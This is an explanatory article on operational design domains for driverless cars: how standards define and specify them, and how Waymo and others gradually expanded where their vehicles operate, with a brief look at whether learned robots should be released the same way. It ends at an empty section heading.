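# Operational design domains and gradual expansion: how driverless cars were deployed, and whether robots should follow

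## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain is the set of conditions that engineers designed an automated system to handle, such as certain roads, speeds, weather, hours and places. The term comes from driverless cars. Driverless taxi companies started with small domains, often a few districts of one city, and gradually expanded them. Makers of robots for warehouses, pavements and homes now have to decide how to release their machines, and driverless cars are the obvious precedent.

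### The definition

The standard definition of an operational design domain comes from J3016, SAE International's vocabulary for driving automation. It defines the domain as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one feature of such a system, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include limits of environment, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) quotes the definition and treats the concept as essential to understanding the safety of such systems. Other standards bodies have adopted the wording, including the British body BSI, whose *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats it almost unchanged and credits SAE.

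The definition usually comes with two examples, and standardland.cz's glossary entry *ODD* gives both. The first is a feature that drives a car only on freeways with fully controlled access, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. The second is a vehicle that drives only within a fixed geographical area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

The freeway feature can be used on any freeway that meets its conditions, with no geographic boundary. Several of those conditions can change within minutes, so a car can leave the domain while staying on the freeway, for example when it starts to rain. The 25 mph vehicle's domain has a boundary that can be drawn on a map, along with a speed limit and set operating hours.

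Real domains combine these elements. In early 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) listed the conditions it had approved for each company. WeRide could operate in San Jose and Santa Clara by day, at up to 50 mph, in weather no worse than light rain or similar conditions. Zoox could operate at any hour, in light rain and fog, but only in Foster City, at up to 40 mph, and in a small part of San Francisco, at up to 45 mph.

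The words "specifically designed" mean that the domain describes what the engineers intended rather than what the system actually does. A car may therefore drive well in conditions outside its domain or fail in conditions inside it.

### Bounded and unbounded automation

J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Systems at Levels 1 to 4 all have a limited domain, but at Levels 1 and 2 a person still does part of the driving, so only Levels 3 to 5 matter here. SAE uses the term *automated driving system* for hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, with or without a limited domain. That task covers steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.

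At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, so nobody has to be ready, but it works only within its domain. A Level 5 system does the same without that limit. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), an international standard for specifying domains, treats Level 5 as unlimited and is aimed mainly at Levels 3 and 4.

A system's level therefore doesn't indicate how large its domain is. A shuttle that drives slowly round a business park in daylight and a taxi that crosses Los Angeles at night can both be Level 4. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary whose driverless taxis provide most of the evidence on gradual expansion, already described its system as Level 4 in 2020. Since then it has progressed by widening the domain while staying at Level 4.

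### Five things that are easily confused

News reports often use "where the cars can drive" for several different things. Five are worth keeping apart.

| Term | Meaning | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | All the conditions for which engineers designed the system | The manufacturer |
| Geofence | A boundary on a map that the system may not cross | The operator, in software |
| Service area | The area where customers can use the system | The operator, as a commercial decision |
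| Permit area | The area where the authorities allow the system to operate | The regulator |
| Actual ability | The conditions that the system could in fact handle | Nobody; testing and experience reveal it bit by bit |

All five differed for Waymo in San Diego in the first days of November 2026.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with the state of California, covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and hours, and in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road, and it limits the cars to a mapped part of the state.

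The permit area was only that mapped territory. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, described it as covering the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. An icy road on that map would be inside the permit area but outside the domain. "The permit" is also ambiguous in California because two agencies grant approval. The DMV decides whether automated vehicles may operate on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may collect fares for carrying passengers in them (Huneycutt, 2026, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*). Waymo had the DMV's approval for the wider territory on 21 November 2025 but waited almost nine months for the commission's.

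The service area was much smaller than either map. It covered part of San Diego and reached north to La Jolla only after an extension that Waymo announced on 27 October. Customers there also could not ride on freeways, although the written domain included them. Waymo sold freeway rides in five markets, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), and San Diego was not among them.

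The geofence is the most changeable of the five. In its statement, Waymo reserves the right to adjust the operating area at any time, for some or all of its cars. If it kept its cars away from the streets around a stadium for one evening, the geofence would shrink for that evening, but the domain and the permit would not change. The geofence can also extend beyond the service area, since a company may send cars without customers to places where it does not yet sell rides.

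A system's actual ability can also differ from its written domain. On 5 November three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The written domain included freeways, and the statement's description of road types made no exception for roadworks, although SAE's stock freeway example does. The DMV spokesperson quoted by ABC News described "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, and the department barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The system was less able to handle roadworks than its domain implied. It could presumably also drive in some places outside its domain, since a car that can handle La Jolla does not lose that ability at the edge of the service map.

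Mixing up the terms leads to bad inferences. A larger service area may mean that the system has improved, or only that the company has bought more cars. A geofence limits where a car can drive, but doesn't keep it from driving in fog. A permit records that a regulator was satisfied with the evidence on a certain date, which doesn't establish how the car will respond to a row of traffic cones.

### From manual driving to public service

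Waymo enters a new place in a fixed order. First, people drive the cars by hand. Next, in *supervised operation*, the automated system drives with a trained operator on board. *Driverless operation* follows, and then public service.

The manual stage is partly for mapping. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*, reports that each deployment begins with a map of the city, which the cars then use to track their position. Supervised operation tests how the system handles local streets while a person can still correct it. Waymo's trained drivers may take over whenever they see fit, and the company expects them to do so more often in unusual traffic.

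In driverless operation, the system drives the whole trip, and no person, on board or remote, is expected to take over any of the driving. Waymo's remote staff can send a car information and directions, but the system still does the driving. Webb and colleagues write that the company examines the system in most detail at this step, because the operator will no longer be there to protect against its mistakes.

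Public service also opens in stages, as it did in San Diego. Waymo's cars began driving there on 3 November 2025. In July 2026 Waymo announced that driverless trips would soon start, at first only for employees. Members of the public came next, invited from a waiting list, as Waymo explained at the start of September in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). The service opened to anyone with the app on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The process took a little over eleven months.

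The order applies to roads and vehicles as well as cities. Webb and colleagues describe each decision about readiness as covering one domain, one use and one type of vehicle, so a change in any of them can send the company back to an earlier stage. When Waymo's Dallas service opened to everyone in August 2026, the city's freeways were still a stage behind its streets. Waymo had not yet begun driverless testing on them, which it called the last step before selling freeway rides there. A month earlier, the company had started running a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board, although the same generation of its driving system was already carrying passengers without one in other vehicles.

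### Waymo's growth since 2020

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and has carried passengers around Phoenix since 2017. By September 2020 its cars had covered over 20 million miles under automated control, in more than 25 cities, but Webb and colleagues counted only 74,000 of those miles as driverless. A trained operator was in the car for the rest, more than 99 percent of the total. California allowed the company to sell driverless rides in San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County in August 2023, and in parts of Los Angeles in March 2024. Waymo opened in four more cities on a single day in February 2026, bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026), and by September it was serving the public in 14 cities.

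Waymo has since added riders in Las Vegas, within a 24-square-mile area. In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five existing markets, adding to a total that Electrek had put at over 1,400 square miles in May. Its cars had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The company reported that month that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a rate at which it covers the 74,000 miles of 2020 in about three hours. The domain can also shrink, as it did in November when Waymo stopped selling freeway rides in every market after the California ban.

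### Learned robots

A learned robot is one whose actions come from a model trained on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Many newer ones use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction, such as "put the cups in the sink", into movements of the robot's arms and hands. The appeal is that one model can attempt many tasks, including some it wasn't trained to do.

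Driverless cars and learned robots both depend on trained models, but a car has a single task, on roads where everyone is supposed to follow the same rules, so its domain mostly describes its surroundings. A learned robot may get a different task each time someone speaks to it, and may have to carry it out among objects its makers have never seen. Its domain would have to limit the tasks and objects as well as the place, and there is no obvious equivalent of the city map for setting those limits.

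Should companies introduce learned robots as Waymo introduced its cars, with a narrow written domain, a person standing by, and expansion only as evidence accumulates? The argument for this is that early failures stay few and happen where somebody is watching. But the method assumes that a company can define the domain's boundary, that the machine or its operator can tell when it has reached that boundary, and that good performance inside it is some guide to performance just beyond it. Driverless cars have tested all three assumptions on public roads, with mixed results, and the assumptions may be less likely to hold in a kitchen than on a freeway.

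## Writing the domain down

Engineers writing down a domain decide which features of the world to mention, where to set the limits, and how to treat everything they leave out. Several published standards offer a vocabulary for this. They largely agree on which features to list but differ on where to start and what the list is for.

### Three vocabularies

ISO sorts operating conditions into three branches. *Scenery* is everything with a fixed position, such as zones, road types, surfaces, signs, junctions and temporary structures. *Environmental conditions* are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity (the radio and satellite signals a car may depend on). *Dynamic elements* are things that move, including the automated car itself. Traffic lights and drawbridges count as scenery because they stay in one place, even though their state changes.

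Each branch divides into finer categories, and anyone who names a broad category includes everything under it. A manufacturer that lists "rain" has included every rate of rainfall. If its system can handle only light rain, it has to state the limit, for example less than 2.5 mm an hour. Likewise, naming a zone includes everything inside it unless the author explicitly excludes something. Limits can also depend on one another. In ISO's example, a car may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

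The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group whose members included Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, advises developers to start from particular streets rather than define a domain by classes of road, because authorities classify roads inconsistently (AVSC, 2020). A developer should choose the streets, record their features and local weather, test the system there to find out what it must avoid, and then write a plain description for the public. One of AVSC's examples covers downtown Detroit in daylight, at up to 35 mph, in light rain or light snow, with wind up to 31 mph, lanes at least 12 feet wide and a working cellular connection.

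The same term can mean different things in different vocabularies. AVSC's "heavy rain" begins at about 7.6 mm an hour and has no upper limit. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the British forerunner of the ISO standard, starts heavy rain at the same rate but ends it at 50 mm an hour, with "violent rain" above that and "cloudburst" above 100 mm. A car built for heavy rain could therefore be inside its domain in a cloudburst under AVSC's definition but far outside it under the British one.

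OpenODD is a machine-readable format for describing operational design domains, from ASAM, an association of carmakers, software suppliers and research institutes. ASAM released version 1.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). A program can use a domain written this way to check whether a planned test falls inside it, or to compare the conditions a car can handle with those in a city. In an example from the concept paper that preceded the standard, a city has dense traffic, cyclists, fog and snow. The car can handle none of these, so it may not drive itself there. The comparison works only if every condition is either inside or outside the domain, so whoever writes the domain has to decide yes or no even for conditions that are probably fine.

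### Conditions that nobody listed

AVSC's Detroit example lists conditions explicitly inside the domain in one column and those explicitly outside it in another. Light rain is in the first column, but moderate rain is in neither, so you can't tell from the table alone whether the car may drive in it.

Whether an unlisted condition falls inside the domain depends on a convention that the author should state. A *restrictive* specification includes only what the author lists, while a *permissive* one includes everything the author doesn't forbid. ASAM's concept paper recommends the restrictive convention by default, although it accepts that a permissive list can be handy for a very wide domain. The restrictive convention also fits SAE's definition better, since engineers can hardly have "specifically designed" a system for something they did not foresee.

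The two conventions differ most over conditions missing from the vocabulary. Suppose the shared list of rain types ends at "thunderstorm" and someone later adds "cloudburst". Under a restrictive specification, cloudbursts were outside the domain before the change and stay outside. Under a permissive one, they were outside only because the vocabulary had no word for them, so the new entry brings them into the domain even though nobody has changed the car or tested it in a cloudburst.

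A restrictive list has drawbacks too. It is longer, and every omission takes away some service. If the author forgets to list hail, the taxis must stop whenever it hails. The list is also less strict than it looks, because of ISO's rule about broad categories. If it includes "downtown Detroit", it permits everything downtown that nobody thought to exclude.

Neither convention helps much once a car is on the road. If nobody thought of a condition, nobody built a detector for it, so the car will probably keep driving whether or not the condition is within its domain. The restrictive convention makes it clear afterwards that the car was outside its domain, which matters for assigning responsibility but doesn't prevent a crash.

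### A small robotaxi domain

The table gives a restrictive specification for a hypothetical company that wants to run driverless taxis in a riverside district with a low-speed bridge. It has ten attributes, with rain and visibility bands from AVSC. The third column counts the values a tester would want to distinguish.

| Attribute | Permitted | Values | How the car can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Main streets, side streets and bridge ramps in the mapped district | 3 | Map |
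| Junction | None, traffic lights, stop signs, roundabout | 4 | Map |
| Speed limit | 25, 30 or 35 mph | 3 | Map, checked against signs |
| Gradient | Level, or up to 8% uphill or downhill | 3 | Map |
| Light | Day, twilight, night | 3 | Clock and cameras |
| Rain | None, light or moderate (up to 7.6 mm an hour) | 3 | Sensors and weather data, roughly |
| Visibility | Over a mile, half a mile to a mile, 800 feet to half a mile | 3 | Sensors, roughly |
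| Road surface | Dry, damp or wet, with no standing water, snow or ice | 3 | Sensors, roughly |
| Traffic | Light, medium, dense | 3 | Sensors |
| Nearest road user | Car, lorry or bus, cyclist, pedestrian, emergency vehicle | 5 | Sensors |

Eight attributes have three values each, one has four and one has five, which makes 3⁸ × 4 × 5 = 131,220 combinations. Rain on a dry road and moderate rain on a damp one hardly ever occur, and removing those combinations leaves 87,480. Testing each of the rest for ten minutes on a single track, day and night, would take about 20 months.

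Even then, each combination would have been tested only once. ISO distinguishes a domain, which describes conditions, from a *scenario*, which adds what the other road users do. For example, a cyclist on a wet side street at dusk may ride straight on, swerve or fall off. Testing 20 behaviours for each combination would require 1.75 million tests, which would take 33 years on the track.

A simulator could run 1.75 million tests, but the values in the table are coarse. "Moderate rain" covers 2.5 to 7.6 mm an hour, and a system might cope with one end of that range and not the other. Dividing each of the ten attributes into ten values would give ten billion combinations, without accounting for how people move. Every further attribute multiplies the total. ISO also asks for tests at the domain's boundary and beyond it, for example to confirm that the system does not start where it shouldn't.

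The specification is short, but it covers far too many distinct situations to test one by one, so testers have to sample. A common compromise is to cover every *pair* of values at least once. Here that takes at least 20 tests (five road users times four kinds of junction), and a well-chosen set would not need many more. But these tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a cyclist, twilight and a wet road.

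The last column of the table raises a separate problem, because some attributes are harder to check than others. The company can check the first four against a map before the service opens, and it can calculate the sun's position for any place and time. The car has to sense traffic and other road users, but it must do that to drive at all. Rain, visibility and road surface are harder to check. Khastgir points out that rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rain falling on the car may be much heavier than the reported average. Any rain limit should therefore specify an averaging period and area. Visibility is a measure of human sight, so it applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, not to radar. AVSC warns that both people and a car's vision system may be unable to see black ice on the road surface.

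AVSC wants developers to define a domain in terms that the system can identify or infer. Yet it notes that "moderate rain" in a description doesn't mean that the car measures rainfall. The phrase is a proxy for how much the rain obstructs the sensors, and it gives riders a rough idea of when to expect a taxi. That is reasonable for riders, but the written boundary is in millimetres of rain while the car's boundary depends on sensor performance, and the two won't always match.

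### Four hard cases

ISO accepts that no practical domain will cover everything that can happen where a car is deployed. Four fairly ordinary events show the limits of the ten-row specification.

**A flooded street.** The specification forbids standing water but permits moderate rain, and an hour of moderate rain leaves puddles along many kerbs. AVSC's Detroit example has the same conflict. It permits wet roads and forbids standing water, but AVSC's definition of "wet" includes possible standing water in low areas. A depth limit would resolve this conflict. Khastgir reproduces the domain of a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park that allowed standing water in "small depths only", without giving a figure. Even a numerical limit would be hard to apply, because a camera sees the surface of the water and not the road beneath it. A company could instead mark the streets that tend to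 flood, as AVSC suggests, and close them when heavy rain is forecast, but this would miss any street that had not flooded before.

**A ramp closed by cones.** The map shows the bridge ramp as permitted. Khastgir lists cones as a kind of road edge and, by implication, under roadworks. If the cones are an edge, the car is still inside its domain and should follow them, but if they are roadworks, which the specification doesn't list, the car is outside. AVSC's second version of the Detroit domain removes work zones from the network in coordination with the local transport department. That covers planned closures but not cones that a police officer put out ten minutes ago. A ban on roadworks in Waymo's written domain would not have been enough to keep its three cars out of the freeway construction zone either, because the cars would still have had to recognise the zone.

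Suppose the traffic lights at a junction go dark. The map still lists it as a junction with traffic lights. ISO allows for scenery whose state changes, and its categories for signs separate permanent from temporary and fixed from variable, but they don't include "broken". It leaves the quality of signs for the author of each domain to define. The company could add a row requiring working lights, or it could treat a dark junction as one with stop signs and let the driving software handle it. Either would work for a single junction, but a power cut could darken fifty at once and perhaps take down the cellular network too, and no row in the table describes the state of the whole district.

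AVSC's lexicon has headings for mist, fog and haze but none for smoke, whereas Khastgir lists smoke and even volcanic ash. The ten-row specification doesn't mention smoke either, but it still covers it fairly well because it limits visibility whatever the cause. Once smoke cuts visibility below 800 feet, the car is outside its domain. Limiting an effect in this way can cover causes that the author forgot. Measurement is still difficult, because how much the air is obscured depends on the particles in it and on the sensor's wavelength, so smoke and fog that look equally thick to a person may affect the car differently.

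### Waymo's filed domain

The domain Waymo filed in California looks very different from the ten-row table. In January, Waymo sent the state's Public Utilities Commission *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which seeks approval of an updated passenger safety plan and attaches the domain as a short statement and two maps. The statement has entries for road type, speed, weather, time of day, area and "dynamic operating parameters". Most of these follow the headings in California's regulatory definition of a domain.

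Apart from limiting the area, the statement rules out only driverless operation on roads with "widespread" snow or ice. It sets no minimum for the snow's depth or how much of the road it must cover, and no numerical limit on anything else. Much of the wording is permissive, with road types introduced by "such as" and weather that includes "other conditions", which would seem to cover smoke. The statement doesn't mention floods or dead traffic lights, but its wording is broad enough that the domain presumably includes both.

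The dynamic operating parameters set more specific limits. Besides adjusting the area, Waymo may restrict its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. If a car meets conditions outside its parameters, the system is supposed to bring it to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state such as being parked off the road. Waymo therefore sets the limits that matter from day to day and can change them, and the statement doesn't give their values.

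There is a good case for this arrangement, because operating limits change often and a company that had to refile every time it relaxed one might put off useful changes, including new restrictions. But an outsider can't tell from the filing whether a particular trip in a storm was within the limits Waymo had set for that night. A domain this wide also gives little guidance about what to test, so the evidence has to come from other sources, chiefly the validation that Waymo says it completes before driverless operation in any new area.

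The filing also covers the expansion of the domain in November 2025. Waymo says that only the geographic area had changed since March of that year, and that the same descriptions apply to both of its vehicle models, the Jaguar I-PACE and the newer Ojai. Two maps show the added area in a lighter shade.

### Deriving a domain from data

All these specifications begin with an expert's list. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, published at the German Aerospace Center in January 2026, Christensen, Köster and colleagues propose deriving the domain from records of operation instead. Their method treats each record as a point with one coordinate for each measured condition, such as speed or altitude.

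Around every acceptable record, the method places a smooth bump that has height 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition *x*, it reads off the height *a* of each bump at that point and combines them into one score:

score(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ)

If two records contribute heights of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold.

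The spacing of the records sets the width of the bumps, so they bridge the gaps where records are dense and stay narrow around isolated ones. If engineers also supply conditions known to be unacceptable, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until the score at each such condition is below a cap. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some acceptable records and decide what share of acceptable conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, for example 10 percent.

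Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on artificial domains whose true shape they knew. On two irregular shapes, the overlap with the true domain (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.855 and 0.775. The *convex hull*, a simpler method that draws a boundary around all the points, including any hollows between them, scored 0.488 and 0.338. On a ring-shaped domain, the two methods scored about the same.

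They then tested the method on preliminary versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, using 622,110 records for its vertical component and 385,925 for its horizontal one. Over 99 percent of the test conditions that the method accepted were in the known domain. But with the threshold set to wrongly exclude 10 percent of conditions, it accepted only 59 percent of those inside the vertical domain and 46 percent of those inside the horizontal one. The 10 percent target applies to conditions like those in the records, and the records didn't cover large parts of either domain. In another test, they removed a region from the vertical domain. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7 percent of the points there, while the new method accepted 4.2 percent, and 0.55 percent once it was given the region's points as known exclusions.

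In the aviation tests, the method erred mostly on the side of caution. It was less dependable with sparse data. On an artificial domain with five dimensions, its overlap with the true domain at a fixed threshold was at most 0.029 under the standard setting for bump width. Christensen and colleagues did not test how the method performs when conditions change after the recording or when some records are mislabelled. They offer the method as a supplement to expert judgement and as one piece of evidence in a larger safety argument.

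The more basic limit is that the method finds conditions that resemble the records, whether or not they are safe. It includes a dangerous condition that appears among the acceptable records and leaves out a harmless one that never appears. The method also uses only the conditions that somebody chose to measure. If a taxi company's records do not show whether the traffic lights were working, a normal evening and a blackout may look identical, and the computed domain will have the same gap as the expert's list. The computed domain also cannot show that a system is ready for a new district, because the company has no records from there until it starts driving there.

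## Choosing where to start and which limit to lift next

A company that expands a domain never fully knows what it will encounter, but it can choose how much to change at once and how much harm a mistake could do.

### Eight limits

| Limit | What lifting it lets in | How bad a failure could be |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Unfamiliar junctions, signs and driving habits | Much as before on similar streets, worse where more people walk |
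| Road type | Merging traffic and ramps on freeways, crowded kerbs at airports | High on freeways, usually low at a kerb |
| Speed | Less time to react and longer stopping distances | Rises steeply with speed |
| Weather | Obscured sensors and poor grip | Moderate to high, and every car in the city faces it at once |
| Hours | Darkness, drunk drivers, pedestrians who are hard to see | High |
| Fleet size | More frequent encounters with rare events, and cars that block streets together | Each crash is no worse, but one software fault can recur across the fleet |
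| Who may ride | Passengers who may need help, such as teenagers travelling alone | Low on a normal trip, higher after a breakdown or crash |
| Supervisor | Mistakes that nobody on board will correct | As bad as the system's worst mistake |

Fleet size, riders and supervision affect the risk, even though they are not road conditions and a written domain may not mention them. A fault that appears once in a million miles might never occur in a fleet of ten cars, but it would occur about four times a week in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week.

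Crash counts are a poor guide to harm. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) compared Waymo's early record with national figures. Rear-end collisions made up 34 percent of American crashes but only 5 percent of fatal ones, while crashes in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist made up 2 percent of all crashes and 33 percent of fatal ones. A company that moves from a suburb to a city centre could therefore see its crash count barely change while the risk of killing someone rises.

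Speed matters because a car's kinetic energy and braking distance both grow with the square of its speed. Both are 3.2 times as large at 45 mph as at 25 mph, and 6.8 times as large at 65 mph. Recovery also gets harder, since a car that stops in its lane is mostly a nuisance on a quiet street but may cause a crash on a freeway.

### One limit at a time

Suppose a company starts driving in rain and on freeways in the same month, and its cars begin braking hard twice as often. The cause could be the rain, the freeways or the combination of the two. If the company had added only rain, it could have compared its cars' driving records before and after the change, and stopped driving in rain if necessary.

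If engineers need three months to judge each change, lifting eight limits one at a time takes two years. Lifting them all together takes three months, but when something goes wrong, any of 255 combinations of changes could be the cause. Changes made one at a time still combine. A company that already drives in rain and then adds freeways has also added wet freeways, unless it allows freeway driving only in dry weather at first.

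*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* gives a move from residential streets with 25 mph limits to roads with mixed speeds and traffic as one example of a change that may need its own readiness decision. When Waymo removes the operator, it aims for "purposeful gradualism", starting with a small domain and few trips and expanding both as the system performs as expected. Webb and colleagues argue that this works partly because Waymo keeps control of its cars. It can spot a problem and change the whole fleet quickly, which is harder for a carmaker that has sold its vehicles to the public.

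Waymo saves time by overlapping the steps. When its Dallas service opened to everyone, Waymo was already running driverless tests at Love Field airport's terminals. Engineers can still judge the airport trips separately from the street trips. But the fleet regularly gets new software, so a change in the cars' behaviour may come from an update rather than the new setting.

### What makes a good first domain

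In an ideal first domain, failures would do little harm, the system would repeat the same manoeuvres many times a day, a car in trouble would have somewhere safe to stop, and enough people would want rides. Few places meet all four conditions. Failures do less harm on quiet streets because little happens there, but for the same reason the system learns little and the service attracts few customers.

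Waymo's first driverless domain was in the East Valley, the eastern suburbs of Phoenix. Schwall and colleagues report that the cars drove day and night on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, but not in bad weather such as heavy rain and dust storms. In early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in the area, and 5 to 10 percent of them were driverless. That is between 50 and 200 driverless rides a week, far too few to support a business.

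The safety record was good. Over 6.1 million supervised miles and 65,000 driverless ones, Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts with other road users, none of which they would expect to cause severe injuries. Twenty-nine of the contacts happened only in simulations of what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. In 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. The cars never hit a pedestrian or cyclist, even in the simulations. But they presumably had fewer chances to hit one on suburban roads than they would have had in a city centre, so the record was weaker evidence about crowded streets.

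A company could reasonably start in a hard city instead. Each mile there brings more cyclists, double-parked vans and jaywalkers, so the system learns faster, and more people want taxis. But the company would then discover its system's worst faults while driving among crowds of pedestrians.

Supervised operation eases this conflict, because a company can learn in hard places with a driver on board and go driverless in an easy one. Waymo had driven 3.5 million automated miles in 20 cities by November 2017, when it announced driverless tests in one part of the Phoenix area.

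Developers can't learn everything from supervised miles. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that driverless operation exposes situations that people or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has an interest in saying so, since it has more driverless miles than its rivals, but the claim is plausible because an operator who brakes early for a hesitating pedestrian ends the encounter before the system has to deal with it.

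### The order in which Waymo lifted its limits

Waymo removed the driver early and spent the following years widening the domain. On 19 October 2017 it began testing minivans in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler with nobody at the wheel and an employee in the back seat, according to *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (Krisher, 2017). Waymo announced that it would invite the public to ride in such vehicles "over the next few months" (Waymo, 2017).

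Waymo began giving some riders driverless trips in the summer of 2019. They were a few hundred people bound by non-disclosure agreements, as Bloomberg reported in *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). On 8 October 2020 Waymo (2020) opened driverless rides to its existing customers, with new ones to follow over several weeks. It planned to bring back rides with an operator later that year, partly to serve a larger area than the driverless cars could.

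Dense city streets came next. By December 2022, Waymo was carrying selected members of the public, without a driver and at all hours, across a large part of San Francisco (Waymo, 2022). Employees could ride throughout the city. Waymo also announced that it had more than doubled its service area in downtown Phoenix and opened a link to the city's airport. Passengers boarded at a station on the airport's train line, so the cars did not have to use the kerbs outside the terminals. Waymo ended its San Francisco waiting list in June 2024 and that August reported a service area there of 55 square miles (Waymo, 2024).

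Waymo took much longer to open freeways to customers. It began offering freeway trips in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, eight years after the Chandler tests and after millions of freeway miles in those regions, as Electrek reported. Only some riders got them at first. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* put the company's Bay Area territory at more than 260 square miles.

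That month Waymo also began driverless operation in Miami, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to follow within weeks. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) described removing the driver, once "a technical feat", as routine. As a result, Waymo opened to the public in four cities on one day in February 2026. In September it relaxed a limit on who may ride, letting 13- to 17-year-olds in Nashville travel alone through accounts linked to a parent's. It had already done this in Phoenix, and it tested the service with a small group of Nashville teenagers before offering it across 50 square miles of the city.

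The order in which Waymo lifted its limits mostly fits a policy of limiting crash severity. Waymo took on complicated slow streets before simpler fast ones, and California reimposed the freeway limit a year after the company lifted it. But Waymo sometimes lifted several limits at once. In December 2022 it announced larger service areas in two cities and an airport link, and in November 2025 it added freeways, an airport and new territory in the Bay Area.

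### Adding snow

Snow is the main limit that Waymo is still working to lift. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a method with four steps.

Waymo treats snow as a range of conditions. Snowfall can be anything from a dusting to a whiteout, the road may be covered or only icy in patches, and ploughed snow can build up along the sides. The company has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow to collect examples and train its models, with regular trips to upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

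The company wants one system for every city rather than a special version for winter. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) compensate for one another's weaknesses, and heaters and cleaning devices keep them clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects poor grip. It also uses the behaviour of other road users as a guide, and each car shares its weather observations with the rest of the city's fleet.

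Waymo validates its system for winter weather by driving in snowy cities, including Detroit, Denver and Washington, and by testing on closed courses how the system responds when the car loses traction on ice. It also runs simulations all year, which cover rare events such as the snowfall in New Orleans in the winter of 2024–25, which Waymo describes as a once-in-100-years event.

Once the system passes Waymo's safety review, the company expands the service under guidelines on when cars may operate in local conditions. The company also prepares its depots to clean and charge cars in freezing weather.

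The last step lets Waymo lift the limit in parts, for example by allowing light snow on ploughed streets and stopping the service in a blizzard. The method is sensible, but Waymo has had little practice in snow. Tens of thousands of miles is less than a tenth of one percent of the 100 million driverless miles that Waymo cites as the experience behind its newest system, and it can practise in real snow for only a few months a year. Waymo also gives no figures for how well the system must perform or how much snow should stop the service.

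Kast and Grainer (2026), in *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, reported the start of driverless testing there in early October, shortly before winter. A month later, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still treated that question as open, both for Waymo and for Tesla, which relies on cameras alone.

### Trucks and Tesla

Driverless truck companies have started on freeways, which Waymo left until late. Aurora, an American developer, made its first commercial driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. A fixed freeway route has few pedestrians and almost no junctions. It provides plenty of practice because the trucks repeat it constantly, and there is demand because freight customers already use it.

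Freeway trucking does badly on severity and recovery. A loaded American truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, and at 65 mph it has over 100 times the kinetic energy of a 5,000-pound car at 25 mph. It also needs a long, clear shoulder to stop on. A truck company accepts that a failure could be terrible and relies on a simple route to make failures rare. Waymo's early suburban service had more varied traffic but lower speeds and much lighter vehicles. For trucks, the natural next step is another freeway, which may resemble the first more closely than San Francisco resembles Chandler.

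Tesla has expanded its service area while keeping supervisors in many of its cars. In Austin the area grew from 20 square miles to about 245 in nearly a year, with roughly 44 cars, and in May 2026 most Tesla rides still included a safety driver, according to Electrek. Its Houston area grew from about 25 square miles in April to around 250 in late October. A supervised service over a large area exposes the system to more varied conditions, and a person can correct its mistakes. But its map isn't comparable with Waymo's, because it doesn't show where the system can drive without a supervisor. A company can also easily enlarge its area without adding cars. Tesla's customers waited over 15 minutes on average, compared with 5.7 minutes for Waymo's.

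### The pace of 2026

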